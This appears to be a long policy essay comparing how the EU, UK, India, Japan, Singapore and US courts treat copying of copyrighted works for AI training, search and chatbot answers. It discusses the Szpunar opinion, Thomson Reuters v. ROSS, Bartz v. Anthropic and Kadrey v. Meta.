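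The European Parliament wants voluntary licences, which collecting societies could negotiate sector by sector, and opposes a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. For training, it asks for a reliable way to exclude works, with the EUIPO keeping the list, which is closer to a better opt-out than to an opt-in. For RAG, it asks for express consent. RAG would therefore face the stricter rule, even though it is the generative technique that most resembles search. This follows from the argument about lost visitors, but it looks odd if the aim is to separate generation from search.

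The Parliament's demands on disclosure go furthest. Developers would have to publish an itemised list of the protected works they trained on and keep records of their crawling. If they did not, courts would presume that they had used a rightholder's work unless they proved otherwise. The Parliament would also bar models from the EU market if their developers had not observed EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. The European Commission, which would have to propose any such law, has so far promised mainly to explore further measures. Under its current template, large developers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, not the individual works.

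### Britain abandons its opt-out plan

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's commercial exception. The government reported that 3% of respondents to its consultation supported this, 81% wanted a licence required in all cases, and 10% wanted the law left alone. Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rightholders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters, so the figures show how well those industries had organised but are a poor guide to public opinion.

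UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance said that individuals could not possibly opt out large volumes of work. Several AI developers also opposed the plan, but because they thought that easy opt-outs would remove too many works for the exception to be of much use.

In March 2026 the government dropped the plan as its preferred option, and technology secretary Liz Kendall said that it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Ministers say they will not reform copyright until they are confident that the change will meet their economic aims, including fair rewards for rightholders and good access to content for developers. Until then, the UK's only data mining exception will remain the one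 for non-commercial research.

The option the 81% supported would require a licence for copying in all AI development, including that of a medical tool that reads scans, so it is not a separate rule for generative training. A separate rule appears elsewhere in the UK government's report, as a possible "focused exception". This could allow copying to build analytical tools for scientific research, or for public purposes such as finding harmful content online, but not to build models whose output competes with the works. The idea has some support among developers, one of whom suggested an exception with stricter conditions for generative uses. The government has not settled the limits of such an exception, but it expects that one focused on research would not cover the training of general-purpose models.

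### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing that AI developers pay royalties for training on copyright works. According to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), developers could train on every work they had lawfully accessed, and rightholders could not opt out. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue to a new central body, and rightholders would have to register their works to receive a share. Royalties would also apply retrospectively, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*.

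The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that the committee behind the proposal rejected both the free TDM exceptions that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted. The proposal addresses the complaint about unpaid use but not the one about consent. Public consultation on it closed in February 2026.

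Open Future, a European think tank, mentions no exemption for search engines in its summary. A search index may not need one, since the licence is for AI training and a program can build an index without training anything. Ranking models are a harder case because they are trained. BananaIP describes the paper as dealing with generative systems, which would exclude ranking models. But Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports a licence for AI developers to train "their systems", which could include them. If so, a search company might owe royalties for a model that only sorts links.

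### Defining the class and matching it to the harm

A separate rule must define which systems it covers. Stober and Dornis acknowledge that the statistical sense of "generative" is too wide, because it includes Naive Bayes classifiers, simple models used for tasks such as spam filtering. They limit their argument to models that produce novel content closely resembling their training data. The UK government similarly notes that people often call a service generative when its output is similar in nature to the creative content behind it. Both definitions depend on output, but the copying happens earlier, when a general-purpose model may not yet have any particular use. Any statutory wording has to account for this difference in timing.

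The class also has to match the harm. The table applies three of the questions that rightholders raise to five systems.

| System | Can its output replace the work? | Did a model learn from the work's expression? | Does it send readers to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine showing links and snippets | Rarely | Not to build the index | Yes |
| Clipping service such as Meltwater's | Often | No | Rarely |
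| Language model that only sorts support tickets | No | Yes | No |
| Image generator | Often | Yes | No |
| Search engine writing answers by RAG | Often | Yes, when its developer trained the model | Sometimes |

A rule for generative training would cover the image generator, which does badly on every question. It would not cover the clipping service, which generates nothing, even though customers can use the service instead of reading the articles. The ticket sorter's developer would need licences, although the sorter harms no author's sales, unless legislators exempted the sorter because of its purpose.

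Such an exemption would be hard to police. Stober and Dornis warn of "TDM whitewashing", in which data collected under the mining exceptions ends up in generative training. The problem is worse with a finished model, because a developer who trained it under the exemption to sort tickets could later let customers write song lyrics with it, without copying any works again.

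## The case for one rule covering all statistical analysis of works

A developer who trains a model on other people's works makes the same copies whether the model later sorts support tickets or writes song lyrics. Supporters of a single rule conclude that the law should treat the copying the same way in both cases, and the same way as the copying behind a search index. Law professors, digital rights groups and AI companies defend versions of this view. Japan has enacted a rule close to it, and in November 2026 an Advocate General of the Court of Justice of the European Union gave it qualified support.

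### Copying that nobody reads

Since copyright does not cover facts, anyone may report how often a novelist uses the word "whale". But counting the word by computer requires copying the whole novel into the machine, and that copy is a reproduction even if nobody reads it.

In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009), the American law professor Matthew Sag argued that copyright exists to control the communication of an author's original expression to the public. He concluded that copying that communicates none of that expression to a human audience, which he called non-expressive use, should not normally infringe, even if the copy is complete and lasts for years.

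American courts had reached similar results before generative AI, and not only in the search cases. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit excused the games company Accolade for copying Sega's programs to learn how to make its own cartridges run on Sega's console. In 2009 another federal appeals court approved the plagiarism detector Turnitin, which stored students' essays in full but used them only to check new essays for matches.

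Supporters extend the principle to trained models. In the earlier example of two sentences about a cat and a dog, the table recorded that "on" followed "sat" twice. That is a fact about the sentences that neither author could own. A spam filter stores similar facts, for instance that "lottery" is more common in spam than in other email. On this view, a language model's weights hold a vast number of such facts.

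Enough facts about a text can amount to the text itself, as the positional index showed. Sag's principle still applies in that case because it depends on what reaches human readers, not on what the machine stores. A search engine may store every word of a book as long as it shows the public very little of it.

### Fair learning

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey applied this reasoning to machine learning in *Fair Learning* (2021). They argued that developers should generally be free to train on copyrighted works, because training often uses a work for a new purpose, even though it leaves the work itself unchanged, and because broad access to data makes AI systems better, safer and fairer.

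Supporters of a single rule argue that licensing is impractical. A training set may contain millions of works with thousands of owners, and no developer could find and pay them all. A right to refuse would therefore prevent the use without bringing authors any money.

The argument that licensing is impractical is weaker now than in 2021. Some developers license material from large publishers, and India's proposed blanket licence would spare developers from finding individual owners. The argument still holds for scattered web pages, whose authors are hard to identify and would each receive very little.

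Lemley and Casey also admitted an exception. If someone trains a system in order to copy expression, they wrote, fair use becomes a much harder question, and their example was a system that makes songs in the style of Ariana Grande. So even the best-known defence of a general right to train does not cover every generative model. (Lemley later represented Stability AI and Meta in lawsuits over training, though he dropped Meta as a client in 2025.)

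In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning. It pointed out that a student cannot rely on fair use to copy every book in a library for personal education, and has to buy or borrow them. This objection is about how the learner gets the books, and supporters of a single rule can accept it. The rule could require lawful access, as the EU does, and still let anyone analyse the works they obtain that way.

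### What a licence rule would also cover

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is more concerned about people who have nothing to do with chatbots. Its *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) describes how copyright owners once called search engines infringement machines and courts disagreed. EFF puts training in the same tradition because the purpose of training is to extract statistical relationships from many works.

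EFF argues that a legal requirement to get permission to analyse works could extend to text mining and ordinary machine learning in science and medicine. Researchers who study huge collections of papers would need licences that are often impractical or impossible to get. Only the largest companies could afford to license millions of works, so a rule meant to restrain them would protect them from smaller rivals, universities and open-source projects.

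This warning applies to the British option of requiring a licence for all AI development. It applies less to a rule limited to generative systems, though even that rule would affect some researchers.

The point about large companies assumes that developers must negotiate a price in advance. Under a royalty set as a percentage of revenue, as in the Indian proposal, a start-up would pay nothing until it had revenue.

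EFF also accepts that workers have good reason to fear displacement, but thinks governments should deal with it by other means, because expanding copyright has never stopped automation.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan has come closest to writing non-expressive use into a statute. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. One example listed in the article is data analysis, which includes extracting, comparing, classifying or statistically analysing the language, sounds or images in a large number of works. Another is computer processing in which no person perceives the expression.

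The article covers commercial use, does not mention the type of model, and has no opt-out. Under the 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a rightholder's objection to AI training is not enough by itself to remove a work from the exception. In these respects the rule is more generous to developers than the EU's.

Some generative training still fails the test of purpose. Under the Agency's guidance, a developer with two purposes loses the exception if one of them is enjoyment. This can happen when someone trains a finished model further on a small set of works so that it will reproduce their expression. Wanting only to imitate a style does not rule out the exception, because a style is an idea. But one artist's pictures may share protected features as well as a style, and training a model to reproduce those features would fall outside the exception. If a model often produces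 close matches to its training works, that may be evidence of the developer's purpose.

The article also excludes any use that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database for data analysis when the database is sold for that purpose.

The developer's purpose is easier to judge for a spam filter, which doesn't show text to anyone, than for a general-purpose language model, which its developer may want to be good at everything. Article 30-4 applies the same starting rule to both, but the language model's developer runs a greater risk of losing the article's protection.

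Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 also contains a broad exception, for "computational data analysis". It covers commercial use, and contracts cannot override it. The Act's illustration is a program trained to recognise images, a non-generative model, so the statute does not directly settle how far the exception extends to models that produce images.

### The Advocate General on training

In Europe, the fullest official support for a broad exception is the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November in Like Company's case against Google. A Hungarian court had asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about Gemini's answers to users. Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training.

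The Court of Justice does not answer hypothetical questions, and Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical for two reasons. Nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. The company was also relying on the press publishers' right, which covers only the "online use" of a publication, and in his view training a model is not an online use. He did accept that Gemini had presumably drawn on the articles to answer users, and he saw legal limits on that.

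Szpunar discussed training anyway, to assist the Court, but warned that some of his views were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. He accepted that developers reproduce protected works when they prepare data and train on it, and he dealt separately with the finished model. Developers therefore need an exception unless the rightholder has agreed, and he concluded that the text and data mining exception generally applies.

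#### Text, context and purpose

Szpunar based this conclusion on the exception's text, context and purpose, which the Court usually considers when interpreting EU law.

The directive's text helps developers because its definition of TDM covers "any automated analytical technique" and leaves open which kinds of information count. The definition does not depend on how the information will be used or whether a later product will compete with the works. Dornis and Stober object that a generative model learns expression, but a description of how authors tend to arrange words is still information.

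The context also supports a single rule. The exception for commercial mining applies to both the press publishers' right and the ordinary reproduction right, so newspaper articles are open to mining on the same terms as other works. Legislators also let rightholders opt out of commercial mining but not of mining for scientific research, which suggests that they meant to protect rightholders by letting them refuse rather than by limiting the kinds of analysis allowed. The AI Act's duty to observe opt-outs supports the same reading.

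The directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for it, mention private firms that mine data for "the development of new applications or technologies", a phrase that fits language models.

#### The three-step test

Lucchi and other critics argue that the three-step test rules out applying the exception to training. Szpunar found that this application passes all three steps.

An exception must pass every step of the three-step test. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) points out that international law imposes this test on every copyright exception, not only those for mining. Szpunar's reading of the definition would therefore not have been enough on its own.

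The disagreement with Lucchi is sharpest over normal exploitation. Lucchi counts a generated text that replaces a licensed one as a conflict, even if it repeats nothing from the original, but someone who thinks copyright protects only expression will not. The three-step test does not specify which kinds of competition matter, so the answer depends largely on a prior view of what copyright is for. Szpunar wrote in his introduction that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications, a view close to EFF's.

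The conditions he attached to training also bear on the last step, unreasonable prejudice, because they let a rightholder avoid the harm. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the opinion, lists them. Access must be lawful, which rules out using obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or bypassing technical protection. Rightholders can opt out in machine-readable form, for example through robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should not visit, or Google-Extended, Google's setting for refusing AI training. Even a sentence in a website's terms of service may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

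Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed rightholders to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires as a way to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out. The summaries will not help an illustrator much, since they do not list individual works.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 premises about markets in the opinion and found no source for 18. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. This criticism probably matters less for training than for generated answers. A publisher can use Google-Extended to refuse training without leaving Google's search results, but may have no such choice over generated summaries.

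#### What the opinion can change

The opinion does not bind the Court. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), states that the judges were beginning their deliberations and would rule later. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, lists the case as under deliberation, and no judgment had appeared by mid-November 2026.

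Cornelißen notes that the Court often follows its Advocates General. If it does so here, it will declare the training questions inadmissible and not decide whether the TDM exception covers training. The European Copyright Society, an association of independent scholars, had seen the case as a chance for the Court to define the scope of permitted training, though it urged caution. Szpunar's reading could influence national courts and later cases, but the question would remain open until another national court refers it with evidence that a developer used the works in training.

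### Washington and Google

In September 2026 the US Department of Justice filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Such a statement gives the government's view in a case to which it is not a party, and does not bind the court. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* (2026), which quotes the statement at length, counts nearly 200 lawsuits against AI companies, mostly over copyright and mostly unresolved.

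The passages that Walled Culture quotes concern policy more than the nature of copying. The Justice Department argues that rules that make AI much harder to develop in the United States would threaten national security and help foreign adversaries without such rules. It adds that language models already help researchers make breakthroughs, and that newspapers, including the *Times*, use them. Like EFF, it warns that only the largest technology companies could pay for licences. It also objects that most of the money would go to established media companies, which own the most text.

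One of its examples undermines the claim that training does not replace anyone's work. The department praises language models because a writer with little money can generate an image to go with an article, which might otherwise have required "a photographer or license". Photographers complain about losing this kind of sale. The department sees it as healthy competition, and on a strict reading of non-expressive use it is, provided the image copies nobody's picture.

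Google made a similar case in a June 2026 policy paper, arguing that training on the public web should remain fair use (Southern, 2026, *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper*). It pointed to opt-out controls, takedown procedures and paid deals for specialised content. Google has a strong interest in the outcome because it sells access to Gemini, is the defendant in the *Like Company* case, and would benefit from one rule for its models and its search engine. The paid deals also suggest that licensing is feasible at least for valuable collections, which weakens the argument that a licence requirement would make training impossible.

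### When the machine writes for people

Nobody read the copies behind Turnitin or Google's book search as an ordinary reader would, and those services showed the public only matches or short extracts. Nobody reads a language model's training copies either, but the trained model writes stories, articles and poems for people. Critics say this output makes the training expressive, even if nobody reads the copies.

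In *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), Benjamin Sobel argued that non-expressive use fits poorly with machine learning that draws value from authors' expression, and that such systems might displace the people whose works they learned from. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with the first point in 2025. It rejected the argument that training is inherently transformative because it has no expressive purpose, reasoning that models learn how authors express themselves.

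A plagiarism detector works as well on dull essays as on good ones because it only looks for matches, whereas a text generator depends on the quality of what it learns from. According to the order in the Anthropic case, the company wanted books partly because they were examples of good writing.

Sag replied in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023) that the principle depends on whether people receive the original expression in the works the developer copied, not on whether they read a machine's output. He argued that generative models mostly break works down into abstract features and recombine them, so little of any one author's expression reaches the reader. In the two-sentence example, a reader who gets "the dog sat on the mat" has received neither author's sentence.

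The same table can produce "the cat sat on the mat", which is one of the originals. Sag wrote that such memorisation is incompatible with non-expressive use, although he then regarded it as an edge case. Memorisation is more likely when a dataset contains many copies of the same work, when an image has an unusual caption, or when the model is large relative to its data. Copyrighted characters are a particular problem, because a model may learn to draw Snoopy from thousands of different pictures without memorising any one of them. Sag therefore proposed precautions for developers, such as removing duplicates from the training data.

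His answer makes the legal status of training depend partly on how much a particular model retains and shows to users. This is a stricter test than whether a human reads the copy. If two developers copied the same books, only the one who let the model memorise them would lose the defence.

Sag's reply deals less directly with the point about good writing. Supporters answer that clear structure, convincing dialogue and a suspenseful plot are techniques that any writer may learn from any book, and that copyright protects only the particular words and details an author uses to carry them out. Judge Alsup took this view in the Anthropic case. He compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. He also noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books,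 and that the case would have been different if it had.

Other authors may well bring that case, and EFF's position allows for it. EFF wants courts to ask whether training is transformative and whether it substitutes for the originals. It praises Alsup's ruling for rejecting the idea that a model infringes merely because its output competes with existing works. In an August 2026 post that Walled Culture quotes, EFF warned that any other approach would give publishers a veto over new works in the same genre or style.

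These replies all depend on judging copying at the input separately from text at the output. Szpunar's questions at the hearing appeared to challenge that separation, and Guadamuz objected to them in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. In the opinion, however, Szpunar kept the two separate. He treated training as generally lawful and placed the main restrictions on what a chatbot retrieves and writes.

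## The case for judging outputs and markets instead of model type

Szpunar treated training a chatbot and answering its users as separate questions. A third position goes further and holds that a court should ignore the type of model, whether it is a search engine, a spam filter or a chatbot, and look at what the system shows people and which works or services it replaces. American fair use already works roughly this way. Under it, the maker of a search tool that generated nothing lost a copyright case over training in September 2026, a result that fits neither of the other positions.

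### A search tool loses

Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described ROSS Intelligence's product in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a case before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. A lawyer typed a legal question in plain language, and the product returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, none of them protected by copyright, without writing any text of its own.

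Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the established legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises.

ROSS hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers borrowed from Westlaw headnotes for many of the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS trained its ranking model on the memos to recognise which passages answer which questions. The model's users never saw a headnote.

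An expert for ROSS identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions and differed from the underlying opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. The appeals court held that those headnotes were original enough for copyright and that using them did not qualify as fair use.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. ROSS argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while ROSS used them only in training. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law. Thomson Reuters had even trained its own AI search function on the headnotes.

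ROSS relied on the Google Books ruling and on older cases that let software companies copy code. The court found that Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading a book and could send readers to buy one, whereas ROSS admitted that it wanted to replace Westlaw. The software companies had needed to copy code to reach unprotected parts of a program, but ROSS could have written its questions from the free judicial opinions. It used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

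The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured ROSS because they were published and largely factual. The amount taken did not favour ROSS, even though ROSS put it at 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because each headnote is a complete work and ROSS had not needed any of them. Most of the evidence of market harm came from ROSS itself. It had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched to it.

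ROSS should have won under Sag's principle of non-expressive use, because no reader received Westlaw's expression. It might also have won if the court had looked only at the tool's output, which consisted of law in the public domain. A system's output can therefore favor its developer while its effect on the market weighs against them, and in this case the market counted for more. One difficulty is that customers who preferred ROSS presumably liked its search results, not the wording of headnotes they never saw. The court's answer is that the headnotes helped ROSS build those results.

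### Whether there was anything to own

The Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, objects to an earlier step. Under copyright's merger doctrine, wording is not protected when there are only a few ways to state a fact, because protecting the wording would protect the fact itself. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) argues that the headnotes mostly copy or lightly paraphrase judges' words, which nobody owns, and that finding creativity in any single headnote is nearly impossible. The trial judge had rejected the merger argument because a point of law can be put in many ways.

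The group repeated the criticism after the appeal, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), and said the court had done "a disservice to fair use". Before the ruling, it had warned that the trial judge's reasoning "could inhibit countless legitimate activities", according to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*. EFF and several library organisations told the court that any copyright in the headnotes was extremely thin.

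The appeals court thought that editors showed enough originality in deciding which points of law mattered and how to state them. It left open whether a headnote that repeats a court's words exactly would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes in the case did. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, sided with Thomson Reuters. Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case* reports LexisNexis's argument that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely. LexisNexis writes its own headnotes, which is fair evidence that Thomson Reuters has no monopoly on the law.

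The dispute matters for any rule based on markets, because a court has to decide what the rightholder owns before it can count the losses. If the headnotes were little more than facts, ROSS took customers from Westlaw by learning public law from it, and the Google Books judges had said that a sale lost because the copy supplied a fact is not a copyright harm.

### Two generative developers win

In June 2025, two judges of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, that training language models on books was fair use on the evidence before them.

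In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. But he did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, which it had built partly for purposes other than training. Anthropic used software to stop Claude from repeating the books to users, and Alsup compared this to Google's limits on snippets. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed his view of training.

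In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama, Meta's family of language models, which Meta had also trained on books from pirate libraries. Judge Chhabria considered three ways training might harm the market for their books.

- Llama might reproduce their books. It could not do so to any useful extent, since even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words of any book.
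- The authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, and no use would then be fair.
- Llama might help people produce so many competing books that the authors sold fewer of their own. Chhabria thought this theory, known as market dilution, could often win.

The authors had barely argued dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found no effect on their sales. Chhabria ruled for Meta but stressed that he had not declared the company's training lawful. The ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who had sued, and he expected that in many cases developers would have to pay.

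The two judges disagreed about dilution. Chhabria answered Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren by pointing out that no child can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He expected the harm to vary with the type of work. Readers who want a book by a famous novelist would still buy it, but machine-written books could crowd out an unknown new author.

Some rightholders made the same argument in the ROSS appeal. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, the Writers Guild of America West and others argued in a joint brief that ROSS had caused direct substitution, lost licensing revenue and dilution. Brinsa reports that the appeals court found harm because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Direct substitution was enough for that finding, and no appeals court has yet ruled on dilution.

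Dilution would be hard to measure. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year, and sales fall to 8,000 after machine-written romances fill the online shops. Suppose a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have written duller romances, and the novelist would have sold 9,200. Copying protected books then accounts for 1,200 of the lost sales, and the other 800 would have been lost anyway. If the developer had left out only this novelist's books, sales might have been 8,001, so copying those books would account for just one lost sale.

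The loss is therefore 1,200 books or one book, depending on whose copying the court counts. American courts ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which favours the larger number. But somebody still has to estimate the 9,200 by predicting the output of a model that may not exist.

### Is search safe and generation not?

The cases do not line up with the type of model.

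| System | Generative? | What users saw of the copied works | Effect on the owner's market | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's book search | No | Short snippets | A few lost sales, mostly to people looking for a fact | Yes |
| ROSS's legal search | No | Nothing | Direct competitor; some customers switched | No |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | No copies alleged | Judge rejected the claim about competing works | Yes for training, no for the pirated library |
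| Meta's Llama | Yes | About 50 words of a book at most | Dilution possible, but no evidence offered | Yes, on that evidence |

ROSS showed its users the least, but it still lost. The decision does not threaten ordinary search indexes, because ROSS's own index held only public opinions and Thomson Reuters objected to the questions used to train the model. But a company that trains a ranking model on a competitor's protected material cannot assume that it is safe because the model generates no text.

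What ROSS means for generative AI is less clear. Montgomery-Reeves explained that ROSS's system was not generative because it created no new expression, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas (2025), had also said that he was considering only non-generative AI. Neither judge decided how a generative developer would fare.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the trial judge's distinction between ROSS and generative AI "murky". He asked what separates the two, and how ROSS's copying differs from the non-expressive uses that courts had approved, such as plagiarism detection. If the distinction has no legal basis, the ruling against ROSS may extend to generative models, or the approvals given to generative training may show that ROSS should have won.

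Rightholders prefer the first reading. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents creative industries and individual creators. The ruling does give developers some cause for worry, because the court refused to treat training as a purpose in itself and asked what the finished product was for. A company that trains a music generator on recordings in order to sell music to the same listeners could face the same objection. So could a developer that took books from a pirate site because buying them was slower.

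A copyright claim against a general-purpose language model is harder to win. The model does many things that no single book does, and few authors whose work is in its training data could show, as Thomson Reuters did, that its maker set out to take their customers. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately. The decision does not bind the federal courts in California and New York, where many of the largest cases are pending.

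### The Copyright Office's spectrum

A month before the San Francisco rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office said that whether training is fair depends on which works the developer used, where it got them, what the model is for, and what controls limit its output.

The Office described a spectrum of uses. It considered non-commercial research or analysis that does not let users obtain parts of the works likely to be fair. It considered copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted content that competes with them unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. It expected many uses to fall in between.

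In one of its examples, a developer trains an audio model on sound recordings. A company that uses the model to make new recordings is trying to satisfy the same listeners as the originals, and its use is at best modestly transformative. Using the model to remove distortion from recordings has a more transformative purpose. The copies and the weights could be identical in both cases.

The Office was wary of RAG. It thought that fetching news articles to summarise them was less likely to be transformative than fetching them to supply links. It also accepted market dilution as a form of harm, though it called this "uncharted territory", and was willing to count lost licence fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Trial judges are divided on whether to count lost fees for training, a point that could settle many cases. Alsup and Chhabria refused to, whereas Bibas had counted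 harm to a potential market for AI training data.

Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* argues that courts should reject the Office's analysis, partly because licensing on this scale is impractical. But it also argues that judges should apply existing law to particular uses and technologies. The Office and its critics mostly agree on this method but disagree about how much weight to give lost licences and competing works.

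### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

European courts have no fair use defence, but Szpunar reached a comparable test for chatbot answers by interpreting the press publishers' right. Like Company claimed only this right, not copyright in its articles.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the exchange behind the case. In July 2023 one of Like Company's free, advertising-funded websites reported that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Gemini for a summary of the article. Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who worried about the dolphins. The article contained none of this. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

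Szpunar proposed that the publishers' right covers a chatbot's use of an article if the chatbot circumvents a paywall or a block on bots to get the article, or if its answer follows the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader can do without the original. Paraphrase does not automatically make an answer lawful, but anyone may repeat facts.

He thought the dolphin answer probably met neither condition. The article had no paywall for Gemini to bypass, and the answer invented most of its details, so it could hardly be retelling the article.

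The test for answers has two parts, output and market effect, and both must be met. A chatbot that states every fact from an article in its own words may still be lawful, even if it saves the reader a visit. This test is narrower than American market dilution, which can count competition from text that repeats nothing. The rule on circumvention concerns how the system got the article, as Alsup's ruling on pirated books did, and applies regardless of the answer.

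#### Consent and responsibility

Google argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots. German judges had accepted a similar argument for image search in 2010, but Szpunar rejected Google's. According to Schrepel, Szpunar noted that the bots that collect pages for chatbots are much like those that index them for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher that blocks them may therefore lose its place in search results, so leaving a site open does not amount to agreement.

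The Hungarian court also asked whether a chatbot's provider infringes when the user's prompt refers to the article, as the dolphin prompt did. The publishers' right covers uses by "information society service providers", which makes Google a more natural defendant than the person who typed the question. Szpunar's conditions also concern how a system gets articles and how closely its answers follow them, both of which the provider largely controls. Users can push a chatbot towards copying by asking for an article line by line, but the provider can make it refuse. If the Court adopts these conditions, a provider will have difficulty blaming the user.

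#### The publisher's bargaining position

Szpunar believed his rules would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position". They could block the chatbots or sue over recognisable answers, and chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news.

Schrepel treats this as the central premise among the opinion's claims about the market, many of which have no source. The opinion's only figure, on how often people search without clicking through, comes from a marketing website, and Google disputes it. Szpunar cited no competition authority, although five had examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and the European Commission had opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months earlier.

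Economists measure bargaining strength by what each side can do if talks fail. A publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's article. Schrepel points out that Szpunar relied on the publisher's dilemma to reject implied consent, then assumed eight points later that the publisher had a strong bargaining position.

Schrepel accepts that several of the unsourced premises are standard and may be right. His objection matters most for the rule on circumvention, which protects only publishers that can afford to put up a block. A judge could still compare a chatbot's answer with an article without knowing about bargaining power, though deciding whether readers can do without the original might require evidence of their behavior.

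### Uncertainty, proof and small rightholders

A rule based on results is hard to apply in advance. Developers copy works before they know exactly what they will sell, and the audio model in the Copyright Office's example could fall on either side of the line depending on a later business decision. Judges also find the line hard to draw. In 2023 Bibas left fair use in the ROSS case to a jury, but in 2025 he decided it himself, against ROSS. ROSS had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the ruling on appeal.

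Only months earlier, in April 2026, the same appeals court had reached a different result, holding that UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, had probably made fair use of technical standards it republished word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a law firm's account of the ROSS hearing, explains that the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. According to the transcript from the Third Circuit (2026), ROSS's lawyer argued that the UpCodes decision required a ruling in ROSS's favour, and warned that the trial judge's reasoning "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". He also conceded that, at some level, ROSS and Westlaw looked the same to a user.

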